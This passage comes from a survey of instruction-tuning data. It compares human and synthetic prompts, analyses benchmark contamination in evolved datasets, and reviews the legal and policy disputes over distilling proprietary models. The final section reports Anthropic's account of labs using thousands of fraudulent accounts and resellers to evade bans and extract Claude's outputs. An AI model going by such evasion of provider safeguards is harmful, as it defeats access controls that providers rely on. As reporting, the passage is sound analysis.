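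That result shows that a small human dataset can beat a large synthetic one, but not that human prompts were the reason. The training answers also differed in length, averaging about 685 tokens in LIMA and about 65 in Alpaca. The test slightly favoured LIMA too, because the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Different people wrote the training prompts, but the two groups had talked enough beforehand to share some assumptions. Alpaca's prompts also weren't evolved, so the test doesn't show how LIMA would compare with WizardLM under equal conditions.

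Zhou, Liu and colleagues also varied the prompts and answers separately. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 examples at a time and used ChatGPT to score the models' responses. Varied questions from Stack Exchange produced a better model than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles, though both sets had excellent answers. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. People wrote all the examples in these experiments, so variety and answer quality matter among human-written examples too.

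*How Far Can Camels Go?* made the widest early comparison, training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets and on two mixtures. None of the twelve came from Evol-Instruct. Of the six tests, only AlpacaEval used an LLM judge, so this table separates it from the other five, which cover knowledge, arithmetic, general reasoning, questions in several languages, and code.

| Training data | Prompts | Answers | AlpacaEval | Average of the other five |
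|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | people | people | 58.1 | 32.6 |
| Four human datasets combined | people | people | 35.0 | 40.1 |
| ShareGPT | people | chatbots | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 21.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 63.1 | 32.5 |
| The human mixture plus three sets with GPT answers | both | both | 56.5 | 42.9 |

ShareGPT had a higher overall average than the human mixture in the paper, 42.0 to 39.2, but only because of AlpacaEval. On the other five tests, the human mixture led by 3.8 points. Leaving out AlpacaEval also reversed the order for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The human data was 16.5 points better on questions in several languages and 11.5 points better on arithmetic, for which it included human-written reasoning steps. ShareGPT was 9.1 points better on code.

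Open Assistant is the closest example here of a chatbot dataset that people wrote from scratch. Training on its 35,000 examples worked about as well as training on 52,000 Alpaca prompts with GPT-4 answers. Open Assistant may have had a small advantage on AlpacaEval, because 188 of the benchmark's 805 prompts come from Open Assistant's test set.

Adding the model-written data to the human mixture gave the highest average, 45.2. The combined dataset was the best on only two of the six tests, but it had no serious weakness.

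### The comparison on a newer base model

*Magpie* (2024) has the most direct later test of Evol-Instruct's data against human prompts. Magpie is itself a way to generate prompts. It gives an instruction-tuned model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues the text by inventing a message that a user might send, and then answers it. The paper's experiments trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on this data and on several older datasets:

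| Training data | Author of the prompts | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 42.9 |
| ShareGPT | people | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 |
| WildChat | people | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |

ShareGPT's small lead over Evol-Instruct on the two chat tests could be due to chance. More surprisingly, evolved prompts lost to ShareGPT's by almost 6 points on GSM8K, after beating them by almost 13 in 2023. The two datasets were practically level on the average of seven knowledge and reasoning tests, at 62.0 for Evol-Instruct and 61.7 for ShareGPT.

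This suggests that the large arithmetic gain of 2023 depended on LLaMA being weak at arithmetic. A base model that has already learned arithmetic in pretraining has less to gain from ChatGPT's worked answers. The comparison doesn't exactly repeat the original experiment, because the evolved dataset is larger and the human datasets may include answers from stronger models than the ChatGPT version used for Evol-Instruct.

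A much newer model also wrote Magpie's answers, so its large lead on the chat tests doesn't prove that its prompts are better than human ones. The same paper has a fairer comparison of two sets that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced, one with Magpie and one with Self-Instruct. The student trained on the Magpie set scored 22.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained on the Self-Instruct set scored 7.2 percent. The Magpie set was three times as large, but the difference in scores is big enough to suggest that how a model is asked for prompts matters a great deal.

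### Human prompts with the same teacher

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, removed the difference in teachers. They took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with 25 chatbots. After they dropped toxic conversations and duplicates, 453,889 prompts remained. They then had the same open models that had produced Magpie datasets answer these prompts, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on equal numbers of examples:

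| Teacher | Examples | MT-Bench, Magpie's prompts | MT-Bench, human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Models trained on human-written prompts scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on a ten-point scale. Ma and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the prompts, but part of it could come from selection, because they kept only the human examples whose answers a language model had scored highest. They kept about one in nine for the smaller set.

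The answers affected the student's score more than the prompts did. When Ma and colleagues trained the student on the chatbots' original answers to the LMSYS prompts, using the best answer where a prompt had several, it scored 4.15. It scored 6.82 when trained on new answers from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. This 2.7-point gain is about four times the advantage of human prompts over Magpie's.

One of the four student models Ma and colleagues tested, OLMo-2-13B, scored higher on MT-Bench when trained on Magpie than on human prompts (6.85 against 6.49). The version trained on human prompts scored higher on the first question of each conversation, at 7.50 against 7.16, but much lower on the follow-up. This Magpie dataset contained conversations with several turns, while the human-prompt dataset kept only opening messages.

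Magpie's prompts aren't evolved either, so this study doesn't overturn the WizardLM result. Its result matches the part of the 2023 table where Vicuna beat Alpaca. With the same teacher model, human prompts beat prompts that a model writes and doesn't then improve.

### Synthetic prompts that beat their human seeds

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gives a model two human prompts on similar subjects from WildChat. The model lists what the prompts have in common and plans a new one before writing it, whereas in Self-Instruct the model goes straight from the examples to a new prompt.

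In this experiment, the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes the answers itself, without a teacher. It answers each prompt 64 times, a reward model picks a better and a worse answer, and the student trains on 5,000 such pairs with DPO. This isolates the effect of the prompts better than the WizardLM comparison did. The scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each with two GPT judges. The filter removes a prompt if any of the student's answers to it gets a low reward, on the theory that a good prompt rarely leads to a bad answer.

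| Prompts | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Human (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

The new method's unfiltered prompts score 3.2 points higher than filtered human prompts, which score 50.7. The lead is 4.0 points if the new prompts are filtered too. It is 7.1 points when neither set is filtered, but the filtered human set is the fairer baseline because the human prompts used as seeds had already passed a similar filter. The filter also had more synthetic prompts to choose from, since it kept the best of 32 written from each pair of seeds.

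Filtering helped the human prompts most, and after filtering they beat Self-Instruct's prompts. Real users send chatbots many vague or broken requests, so a raw sample of human prompts understates how good the best ones are. The new prompts were more complex than the human ones and drew longer answers. Yu and colleagues adjusted the rewards for length during training, but Arena-Hard's scores had no such correction.

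Synthetic prompts had a larger advantage on reasoning problems. Yu and colleagues started from 893 questions in s1K, a small, carefully curated set, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning. The model averaged 44.6 percent on four mathematics and science tests after training on the original questions, and 54.2 percent after training on the same number of synthetic ones. It averaged only 42.7 percent after training on 5,000 questions from plain Self-Instruct.

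Much of this gain may come from matching the difficulty of the questions to the model's ability. The filter used here discards a new question when the model's most common answer differs from the answer produced when the question was written. This removes faulty questions, but also questions that are too hard for the model. The s1K questions were chosen to be challenging, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns little from reinforcement learning on problems it almost never solves. The synthetic questions may therefore have worked better partly because they were easier, whereas Evol-Instruct is meant to improve training by making prompts harder.

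PromptCoT 2.0 (Zhao et al.) reports a similar advantage for synthetic problems paired with a teacher model's solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.1 percent on the 2024 AIME after training only on synthetic problems, higher than models trained on human-written or mixed collections. The model that wrote the synthetic problems had been trained on thousands of human-written ones.

### Human material in newer synthetic data

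By 2026, most work on instruction data had moved to synthetic prompts, partly because the supply of human-written ones was limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the amount of human-written material available online limits the size of collections built from human benchmarks. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) had already described real users' instructions as more suitable for tuning than synthetic ones, but difficult to collect at scale.

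Some of the newest methods therefore use human input other than finished prompts. *HSS-Synth* (2026) derives instructions from existing documents in the humanities and social sciences. It compared this data with 14 leading open datasets by training Qwen3-8B-Base on 230,000 examples from each. The model trained on the document-based data had the highest average score across 16 benchmarks and nearly matched Qwen's own instruction-tuned model. The comparison controlled for the number of examples but not for the teacher models, so it ranks whole datasets rather than their prompts alone.

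*FineInstructions* (2026) turns real users' queries into templates. For example, a query about one illness could become a template for asking about any illness. The method uses these templates to turn pretraining documents into enough instructions and answers to replace ordinary next-token training on the same text. A model produces the individual prompts, but their form still comes from real users' queries.

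## Test questions leaking into evolved data

Most of the evidence for evolved prompts comes from public tests, especially HumanEval and GSM8K. If a student model has trained on a test's questions, its score is a poor guide to how it would do on others. Training data is contaminated when it contains test questions or close paraphrases of them. This can happen by accident, and Evol-Instruct can cause it in several ways.

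### Four ways for test questions to get in

The seeds may already contain test questions. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and Code Alpaca, the dataset that Luo and colleagues evolved for WizardCoder, includes a request for the same program. That request stays in WizardCoder's training data, which includes the seeds as well as the evolved prompts.

The evolver can also write a test question by accident. Many test problems are standard exercises, such as computing the nth Fibonacci number. A model that writes tens of thousands of programming problems will probably produce some of these even if its training data did not include the test.

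Third, the teacher may have memorized the test. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's report that 25 percent of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data. A prompt that resembles a test problem could then lead the teacher to reproduce the memorized solution, and the student would train on it. A filter that compares only the prompts could miss the copied solution.

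Finally, the seeds may come from the benchmark's own training split. GSM8K and MATH both include training problems, and WizardMath evolves these. This is legitimate, but the student model then trains on thousands of variations of problems from the same collection as the test questions. A high score therefore shows that it can solve problems of that kind, not that it is good at mathematics in general.

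GSM8K's training and test questions can also be very similar. In one test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The question asks for the sum of the father's and brother's ages now, which is 50. In a training question, Diane is 16, the same relationships hold when she turns 30, and the answer is 47. The only substantive differences are the names and numbers. GPT-4 rewrote each WizardMath seed six times per round, so it could easily have turned Diane's problem into one very like Emil's. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such a pair counts as contamination.

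### A paraphrase that word matching misses

The usual check is to search the training data for long sequences of words or characters that also appear in a test. GPT-3's developers looked for 13 matching words in a row, and GPT-4's for 50 matching characters.

Yang and colleagues show how rewording defeats this kind of check. In a GSM8K test question, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", Janet "consumes" three, and "makes" becomes "earns" in the final question. The longest sequences the two versions share, such as "muffins for her friends", are four words long, so a search for ten matching words in a row finds nothing. Yet both versions have the same solution: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, which sell for $18.

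To measure how much such paraphrases can help, Yang and colleagues reworded whole tests and trained 13-billion-parameter models on them:

| Test | Student | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval | Code Llama | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval at the time. Even training Code Llama on HumanEval problems and solutions translated into C raised its score on the original Python version to 48.2 percent.

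This experiment is an extreme case because the student models trained specifically on reworded test questions, with 16 passes over the MMLU ones. WizardCoder's student made only about 1.3 passes over 78,000 examples. The experiment therefore shows that a paraphrase can give away the answer, but not that a few paraphrases in a large dataset will noticeably raise a score.

### A detector that compares meanings

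Yang and colleagues also built a two-step detector. For each test question, an embedding model finds the k training examples closest in meaning. GPT-4 then checks whether each one is a reworded version of the question.

The second step is needed because similarity scores alone require a cut-off, and no single value works everywhere. A cut-off that suits MMLU's algebra questions misses paraphrases in sociology. Yang and colleagues tested the methods on pairs of questions, half paraphrases and half random, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed paraphrases or false alarms. Their detector scored at least 0.94 on reworded and translated questions from MMLU and HumanEval, while matching ten-word sequences scored 0.

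They then searched real training sets:

| Training set | Test | Test questions with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | HumanEval | 13 of 164 (7.9%) |
| StarCoder's pretraining data (a sample) | HumanEval | 26 of 164 (15.9%) |
| MATH's training problems | MATH | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| WizardLM's evolved instructions | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

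So WizardCoder's seed data, Code Alpaca, contained matches to test questions. Evol-Instruct-Code has 78,300 examples, close to the size of WizardCoder's own dataset, but Yang and colleagues don't identify it as the same data. It has fewer matches than Code Alpaca, which may mean that evolving problems makes them less similar to the test questions. But the search of Code Alpaca examined only the closest example for each test question, so it could have missed some paraphrases.

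StarCoder, the base model for the smaller WizardCoder, was pretrained on data that also contained HumanEval problems, so cleaning the evolved data could not have removed all of WizardCoder's exposure to them.

Some matches are debatable. One MMLU question asks which of four descriptions fits the term "nuclear family", and the matching WizardLM instruction asks for a definition of the term. The instruction and its response give the student the answer, but the instruction is also an ordinary general-knowledge question.

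### The checks in WizardCoder and WizardMath

Luo and colleagues checked whether evolving made WizardCoder's data more like HumanEval. For each of the 164 test problems, an embedding model retrieved the closest example from each round, and GPT-4 rated the similarity of the two from 1 to 10. The average rating stayed fairly low and didn't rise over the rounds. They took this as evidence that the gains came from more complex data.

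An average can easily hide contamination, though. Suppose 21 test problems have a near copy in the data that GPT-4 rates 9, and the other 143 have nothing closer than a 2. The average is

$$\frac{21 \times 9 + 143 \times 2}{164} \approx 2.9$$

This average looks low even though more than an eighth of the test has leaked. A steady average also doesn't show that the seeds were clean, because it would stay the same if the seeds contained 21 paraphrases of test questions and each later round preserved them. The comparison shows only that evolving didn't make the data more similar to the test on average.

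Luo and colleagues also filtered the data. They retrieved the five closest training examples for every test problem, asked GPT-4 to judge yes or no whether each one matched, and removed the matches. The procedure is almost the same as Yang and colleagues' detector, and it should have caught many of Code Alpaca's paraphrases if the seeds were filtered too. But Luo and colleagues don't report how many examples the filter removed or how the student model scored without it.

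*WizardMath* reports that a contamination filter removed 30,000 of the 448,000 instructions left after deduplication, or 6.7 percent. For each GSM8K and MATH test question, the filter retrieved the five closest training instructions. GPT-4 judged their similarity to the question, and the filter removed the two most similar.

The two tests have 6,319 questions together, so a single search that removed two instructions for each question would eliminate at most 12,638, far fewer than the 30,000 removed. The developers may have searched each round separately. The 30,000 instructions were not necessarily all leaks, since a strict filter also discards harmless instructions that resemble test questions.

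The count of 448,000 suggests that the original problems went through the filter too. Six rewrites of 15,000 seeds in each of five rounds make 450,000 instructions, and adding the seeds and subtracting the 17,000 duplicates gives 448,000. Removing paraphrases of test questions with that filter would address the overlap that Yang and colleagues found between MATH's training and test sets. The reward models used another 90,000 evolved instructions, but the developers don't give a separate removal count for them.

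### Scores before and after cleaning

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, measured how removing leaked problems from a student's training data changes its scores. They had noticed that the choice of training set affected HumanEval scores a lot but had little effect on LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems from programming contests.

They measured leakage with an index based on n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. If T is the test, R is the training set and G(x) is the set of n-grams in x, the index is

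$$\text{TLI} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\; \max_{r \in R}\; \frac{|G(t) \cap G(r)|}{|G(t)|}$$

For each test problem, this takes the largest share of its n-grams found in any one training example, then averages the shares. Most code datasets scored around 5 percent. Wang and colleagues cleaned three that scored higher and trained Llama-3-8B on each version:

| Training set | Leakage index (%) | Examples removed | HumanEval (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
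|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 8.9 → 4.8 | 0.7% | 61.0 → 59.1 | 13.5 → 12.3 |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 43.2 → 4.9 | 2.8% | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |
| Code-Feedback | 30.5 → 4.6 | 3.4% | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |

The paper's text describes all three as exceeding 30 percent, which contradicts its own figure for Codefuse-Evol-Instruct.

Code-Feedback, a set of conversations that include corrections to code, shows the pattern expected from leakage. After cleaning, its student solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems but did no worse on the new problems in LiveCodeBench. The evidence is less clear for the two evolved datasets, whose students solved only three and four fewer HumanEval problems and also scored lower on LiveCodeBench. For Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, the LiveCodeBench score fell by 15 percent of its original value and the HumanEval score by less than 4 percent. The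 removed examples may also have been useful practice for new problems, or the differences may be noise.

Magicoder-Evol-Instruct is the evolved part of MagicoderS's training data. *WaveCoder* (2023) also found serious leakage in it by comparing embeddings of its code with those of HumanEval's solutions. Wang and colleagues removed about 3,100 examples from it, or 19 for every HumanEval problem. That many near matches could mean that someone used test problems as seeds, which Wang and colleagues consider a likely cause of leakage in such datasets. But GPT-4, which evolved the dataset, could also have reproduced test problems from memory.

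Like other such measures, the index tends to miss paraphrases. Code Alpaca scored 3.4 percent, the lowest score Wang and colleagues report for any dataset, even though Yang and colleagues' detector found paraphrases of 12.8 percent of HumanEval in it. A dataset that scores near 5 percent may therefore still contain many reworded test problems.

### Evolved code data on new problems

Comparing the cleaned evolved data with OSS-Instruct, which starts from snippets of real code, gives a rough idea of how much HumanEval scores can mislead. The student trained on cleaned Magicoder-Evol-Instruct scored 65.9 percent on HumanEval, and the one trained on OSS-Instruct scored 54.3 percent, a difference of 19 problems. On LiveCodeBench, which has new questions, they scored 13.0 and 12.8 percent.

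Wang and colleagues suspect that their cleaning missed some leaked test questions. Another possibility is that HumanEval's short exercises resemble the evolved problems more than contest problems do. LiveCodeBench was also very hard for these student models, which left little room for their scores to differ.

The same reversal appears among released models. The version of MagicoderS based on the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama scored higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HumanEval, 70.7 percent to 61.6, but lower on LiveCodeBench, 11.4 percent to 14.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat MagicoderS by six points on HumanEval but scored nearly twice as high on LiveCodeBench, at 21.4 percent. The comparison includes no WizardCoder model.

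Training on harder examples still seems to help on new problems. Wang and colleagues evolved Code Alpaca for four rounds and trained a scorer to predict which round an instruction came from. They used the predicted round as a measure of complexity to select examples from a pool of 336,000. On LiveCodeBench, a student trained on the 40,000 most complex examples scored 13.3 percent, compared with 11.5 for a random 40,000. With 80,000 examples, the scores were 15.0 and 11.8. Selecting for working code and variety as well as complexity raised the score to 16.5 with 40,000 examples and 16.8 with 80,000. On the same benchmark, the resulting models, called XCoder, beat the student trained on cleaned Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, although they scored at least eight points lower on HumanEval.

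### New arithmetic questions

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a replacement for the GSM8K test. Annotators wrote the 1,205 problems without using language models. The researchers matched the problems to GSM8K's in estimated number of solution steps and size of answers, and had other people solve each one independently.

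GSM1k and GSM8K are very similar. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. A model that does worse on GSM1k is therefore probably overfitted to GSM8K, meaning that its score depends on features of that test.

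Zhang and colleagues did not include WizardMath. The closest models in their results are Xwin-Math, which was trained on problems expanded from existing ones, and Math-Shepherd, which used synthetic data to train a reward model for solution steps. Comparing each with its base model gives the share of its GSM8K gain that also appears on GSM1k:

| Model | Base model, GSM8K / GSM1k | Trained model, GSM8K / GSM1k | Share of gain remaining |
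|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math 7B | 14.1 / 11.6 | 55.2 / 49.2 | 91% |
| Xwin-Math 13B | 23.6 / 24.6 | 66.0 / 59.6 | 83% |
| Xwin-Math 70B | 55.2 / 54.4 | 80.6 / 77.2 | 90% |
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral 7B | 39.1 / 36.4 | 82.6 / 75.4 | 90% |

The trained models dropped by 3.4 to 7.2 points between the two tests, but most of their gains were real. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. With worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format, Xwin-Math's drops shrank to between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while Math-Shepherd's rose from 7.2 to 7.4 points.

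The drops could also have causes other than leaked questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions a relatively low probability. Its reward model may have passed on information about correct reasoning for GSM8K without the student ever training on the test questions. WizardMath also uses a reward model that scores steps, so it could have the same problem.

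Developers can also overfit to a test by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it, as the first WizardCoder paper did when it used HumanEval to decide when to stop evolving the training data. Searching the training data would not detect this kind of overfitting.

### WizardMath on seven other tests

GSM1k imitates GSM8K's style, so it can't show whether a model has learned only that kind of problem. WizardMath's developers addressed this with seven other tests, which range from school to college and competition mathematics. These are the average scores in percent:

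| Base model | Before training | MetaMath | MathScale | WizardMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.6 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4.7 | 24.2 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 13.4 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 45.7 |

MetaMath and MathScale are other methods of generating mathematical training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 37.9 percent on the same tests and GPT-4 averaged 49.5.

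The Mistral student's 32-point gain is strong evidence that WizardMath did not mainly memorize GSM8K and MATH. Its lead over MetaMath is also about as large here (14.8 points) as on GSM8K (12.8 points). The lead on MATH is 26.8 points, so some of WizardMath's advantage there may be specific to MATH, but the tests differ too much in difficulty for a direct comparison.

Scores on the individual tests varied widely around the average. WizardMath's Mistral student solved 71.2 percent of Math23k's problems but only 24.8 percent of the college problems and 24.5 percent of one set from China's university entrance exam. The contamination check covered only GSM8K and MATH, so GPT-4 could have introduced questions from these seven tests without the developers noticing.

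### Tests that change their questions

Some recent work changes the test instead of searching the training data. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, a 2025 paper, automatically rewrites the code in tests of code understanding without changing what the programs do. All ten language models it evaluated did significantly worse on the rewritten versions, and some models' rankings changed dramatically. Memorization would produce this result, but so would rewritten code that is harder to follow.

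Rewording a test with a language model can also leave some questions with wrong reference answers, so a model's correct answers may be marked wrong. Neither approach shows whether leaked questions came from pretraining, the seeds, the evolver or the teacher, so attributing a lower score on a changed test to evolved data requires a comparison with the base model.

### How much of the gains could be leakage

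Leaked HumanEval problems in Code Alpaca, WizardCoder's seed data, can't easily explain why evolving the data helped. The model trained on the seeds alone had the same leaked problems in its data and solved 75 of HumanEval's 164 problems, while the model trained on the seeds and evolved data together solved 98. At 200 training steps, the seed-only model would also have seen each seed more often, about five times compared with about 1.3.

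The evolved rounds could still have added test problems. If WizardCoder's data had as many paraphrases as Evol-Instruct-Code, and each one led to an extra solved problem, leakage would account for 13 of the 23 problems gained. That is close to a worst case, because Luo and colleagues filtered their data and many of the leaked problems are easy exercises that the seed-trained student could probably solve already. When Wang and colleagues used word matching to clean evolved data, the model trained on it solved only three or four fewer problems. A similar effect would explain about a sixth of WizardCoder's gain from evolving, though word matching may have missed some paraphrases.

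The closest evidence for WizardMath comes from Xwin-Math and Math-Shepherd, which lost 9 to 17 percent of their GSM8K gains when tested on new questions. If the Mistral student lost the same share of its 48-point gain, it would lose about 4 to 8 points. This is a rough estimate because it assumes WizardMath resembles those models, and it covers all overfitting to GSM8K, including any from leaked questions.

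Leakage matters least for WizardLM's knowledge scores. Paraphrases of 75 MMLU questions could raise its MMLU score by at most about half a point, which is less than its 2.1-point lead over Vicuna. No comparable count of paraphrased questions exists for GSM8K.

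## Training on the outputs of proprietary models: contracts, law and policy

OpenAI's models wrote nearly all the answers in the main Wizard datasets, and OpenAI's terms restrict what people may train on them. In 2023, this restriction was mostly a problem for researchers who wanted to share data. By 2026, the American and Chinese governments were in a dispute over training on the outputs of proprietary models.

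### What the terms forbid

Since 2023, OpenAI's terms have barred people from using its output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". The terms for business customers make exceptions for training models that sort or classify data, if customers don't distribute them, and for tuning OpenAI's own models through its service. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms prohibited using Claude "to train competing AI models" without approval, and Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar clause. Reuters described OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions similarly in a November 2026 report, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

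Whether a customer breaks these clauses depends on what it does with an answer. A company can send the same prompt to help a user or to build a training set, and it will get the same kind of reply. It is also unclear how similar a model must be to the provider's to count as competing. The 13-billion-parameter WizardLM posed little commercial threat to ChatGPT, but anyone with the weights could have built a chatbot on it.

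### What the Wizard team released

The Alpaca team at Stanford limited its model to non-commercial use, citing both LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms. The Wizard team later restricted the first WizardLM's code, data and weights to academic research.

The WizardLM team published 70,000 of the model's evolved pairs, and later 143,000 pairs evolved from Alpaca and ShareGPT. It left the original ShareGPT conversations out of the second set for licensing reasons and told users to find and merge them themselves. In the summer of 2023, the team published the weights of WizardCoder and WizardMath but held back the training data. It explained on GitHub that its company's rules on releases had changed and that the company's legal team was reviewing the data. Later researchers therefore had to work with re-created versions of WizardCoder's dataset.

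Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had its own agreements with the company, so OpenAI's public terms may not have applied to the Wizard researchers. Outsiders who re-created the data with their own accounts could not rely on those agreements. By April 2024, Microsoft had released the largest WizardLM-2 model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The licence covers only the rights Microsoft holds, so it does not rule out someone else having a claim over the training data.

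### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Under US law, a company could bring several kinds of claims against a rival that trains on its model's outputs, but none fits the situation well. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) found that AI companies had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had not sued for damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms.

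Breach of contract is the most obvious claim, but a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a published dataset of ChatGPT's answers may never have accepted OpenAI's terms. Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims based on X's terms against a company that copied public posts, partly because they would have given X a private copyright system. By contrast, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a software licence against a man who had copied telephone listings, even though copyright didn't protect the listings. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use.

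Copyright in the outputs is a weaker basis for a claim. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and an answer that ChatGPT writes on its own has none. OpenAI's terms also assign whatever rights exist in an output to the user. OpenAI would therefore have trouble showing that the copyright exists or that OpenAI owns it.

A trade-secret claim requires information that the owner keeps secret and that someone took by improper means. An answer sent to a paying customer isn't secret. Federal law counts misrepresentation as improper means, but not reverse engineering. The best precedent for an AI company may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), about a program that collected insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking enough quotes could misappropriate the underlying database, even though anyone could look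 up a single quote. It is an open question whether this reasoning covers a model's behaviour, which isn't stored as a list of answers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorized access to computers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the Act, but that continuing to use the site after the owner has explicitly withdrawn permission can. A lab that opens new accounts after a ban is therefore in a worse position than one that uses a single account in its own name for a purpose the terms forbid.

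| Conduct | Contract | Copyright in outputs | Trade secrets and computer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab buys answers under its own name and trains a competing model | the main claim, if the clause is enforceable | weak | weak |
| A researcher trains on someone else's published dataset | weak, without any agreement to the terms | weak | weak |
| A lab uses false accounts to get around a ban | strong on access as well as on training | weak | stronger, because of the deception |

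Even for the last kind of conduct, the Center for Data Innovation's *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026) argues that computer-fraud and trade-secret law are probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated campaigns. An American court's judgment may also be hard to enforce against a company in China.

Henderson and Lemley think many of the terms should be unenforceable because they discourage good-faith research, constrain competition and create copyright-like rights where none should exist. They accept that companies would then have fewer tools against harmful misuse, but would rather have legislatures decide which uses to restrict than leave it to "private fiat".

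### Anthropic's accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to its post, the companies went through resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

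| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting replies to politically sensitive questions | request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer vision | metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents and tool use | metadata, infrastructure, and timing against its product plans |

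Some of these uses resemble the Wizard methods. The companies collected answers to train on, and DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, as GPT-4 did for WizardMath's reward models. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked solutions for a student model to train on.

DeepSeek's share is less than 1 percent of the exchanges, and about a quarter of the 624,000 requests that Xu and colleagues sent to ChatGPT to build WizardLM's data. MiniMax's share is about 21 times as large as WizardLM's total. But an exchange can be a one-word grade or a session of programming work, so the counts are a poor measure of how much a student model could learn from the exchanges.

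Anthropic describes its attribution methods and expresses high confidence in the results, but it didn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the results. It reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A lab collecting training data would do that, but so might any heavy user who wanted the best model. The resellers also mixed this traffic with other customers' requests, so someone had to decide which exchanges to count.

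OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to a House committee that month. The part that Defense One (2026) quotes is more cautious and refers to evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models through new, concealed methods. When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies that Anthropic named had responded publicly.

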